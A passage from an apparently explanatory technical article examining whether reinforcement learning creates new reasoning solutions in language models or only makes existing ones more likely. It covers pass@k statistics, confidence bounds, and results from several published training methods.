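- **Newly likely.** The success probability p rises from a very small value to a useful one, such as from 0.001 to 0.2.
- **Absent before.** The base model could not have solved the problem with any number of attempts.

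Sampling can establish the first directly, though for a single problem it takes several successes to rule out luck. Establishing the second requires estimating p for both models. No finite number of failures can prove the third, because failures only put an upper limit on p.

Cai and colleagues calculate that limit. Setting the chance of K failures in a row, (1 − p)^K, equal to 0.05 gives 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K, as the largest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

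| Failures in a row, K | Largest plausible p |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Failing every attempt doesn't show that a model's success rate on a problem is zero. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, but would almost certainly solve it in 5,000. Zhai and colleagues report five newly solved questions that their untrained model didn't solve in 64 attempts, so its success rate on any one of them could have been up to about 4.6%. Cai and colleagues report 226 newly solved questions that their untrained model didn't solve in 256 attempts.

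A model usually can't lack a correct solution entirely, because it gives every token a probability above zero. Any correct solution that fits within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing, and with unlimited attempts every model would solve every problem that has such a solution. Some sampling methods do reduce the probability of certain solutions to zero. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. But a solution that is impossible under that setting becomes possible under a looser one, so its absence depends on the sampler as well as the model.

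A single success with valid reasoning is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. Yue and colleagues' reading of the rare solutions therefore shows that the base model could already solve particular problems, but not that it could already solve everything the trained model can.

How small p was before training is a more useful question. Drawing more samples from the base model is the simplest way to find out, and only the disputed problems need them. The trained model can also help, because the base model's p equals the average of

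r(y) · π_base(y) / π_trained(y)

over answers y sampled from the trained model, as long as that model can produce every correct solution that the base model can. Each correct answer counts according to how much more or less likely the base model was to write it. For long answers, a few samples tend to dominate this average, and a small sample will usually give too low an estimate. Even so, it can reveal whether p was closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, a difference that a few hundred failures cannot detect.

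A drop in pass@k likewise doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. If its probability p of solving a problem in one sample falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its pass@256 on that problem drops from 92% to 23%, but the model can still solve it. Yue and colleagues say that training narrows a model's reasoning boundary, but they have shown only that the trained model solves fewer problems within the number of samples they tested.

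### What pass@k training adds to the dispute

The main gains reported for PKPO, MaxPO and Tang and colleagues' rule are over models trained for pass@1. Beating those models is a weaker test than beating the base model at large k. If pass@1 training lowers pass@256 from 70% to 64% and pass@k training lowers it to 68%, pass@k training does better but still leaves the model with less coverage than it started with.

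Chen, Qin and colleagues compare their puzzle-trained models with untrained ones, but only at eight attempts per puzzle, where sharpening alone could produce the gain. A model with a 2% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has a 15% chance of solving it within eight attempts and a 99% chance within 256, so a base model that looks weak at eight attempts may already be able to solve nearly every puzzle in 256.

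Several other methods have scored above the base model with 64 or more attempts (in percent):

| Training | Test problems | k | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with groups of two (Plyusov and colleagues) | Six math benchmarks | 256 | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring (Zhou) | Omni-MATH | 256 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| SPS, 1.5B model (Huo and colleagues) | Five math exams | 128 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
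| Curriculum with a teacher (Cai and colleagues) | Three math benchmarks | 256 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| GRPO for a search agent (Zhai and colleagues) | Linked searches | 64 | 77 | 81 |

None of these methods uses a pass@k reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' Bayesian Boundary Gating comes closest, because it weights problems by their expected gain in pass@k. It kept pass@256 at or above the base model's. Plyusov and colleagues' result is the table's most direct counterexample to the claim that RLVR has to reduce coverage, because it used neither a teacher nor a new advantage formula. The doubt about independent measurement applies to Zhou's result, and Zhou claims only to preserve solutions the base model already had.

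Passing the stronger test would not show that a method creates new solutions. Raising the per-sample success rate p from 0.005 to 0.02 lifts pass@256 from 72% to 99% by making existing solutions more common, and pass@k training is well suited to this kind of improvement. A pass@k reward gives no learning signal on a problem the model never solves, so new solutions to that problem have to come from what the model learns on other problems.

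All of these results come from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. They don't show whether reinforcement learning has added reasoning ability to the frontier systems of 2026. The same test would require many samples from the version of each system that existed before reinforcement learning, and the leading commercial developers generally don't release those versions.

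On an open model, the test takes a manageable amount of compute because most problems can be dropped after the first pass. The base model, a GRPO model and a pass@k model each make 256 attempts at every held-out problem. The base model then makes several thousand more attempts at the problems that only the pass@k model solved, and someone reads the successful solutions from both models. PKPO's gains on ARC-AGI-1 would be a good place to start, since ordinary training left most of those puzzles unsolved and a correct output grid is hard to guess.
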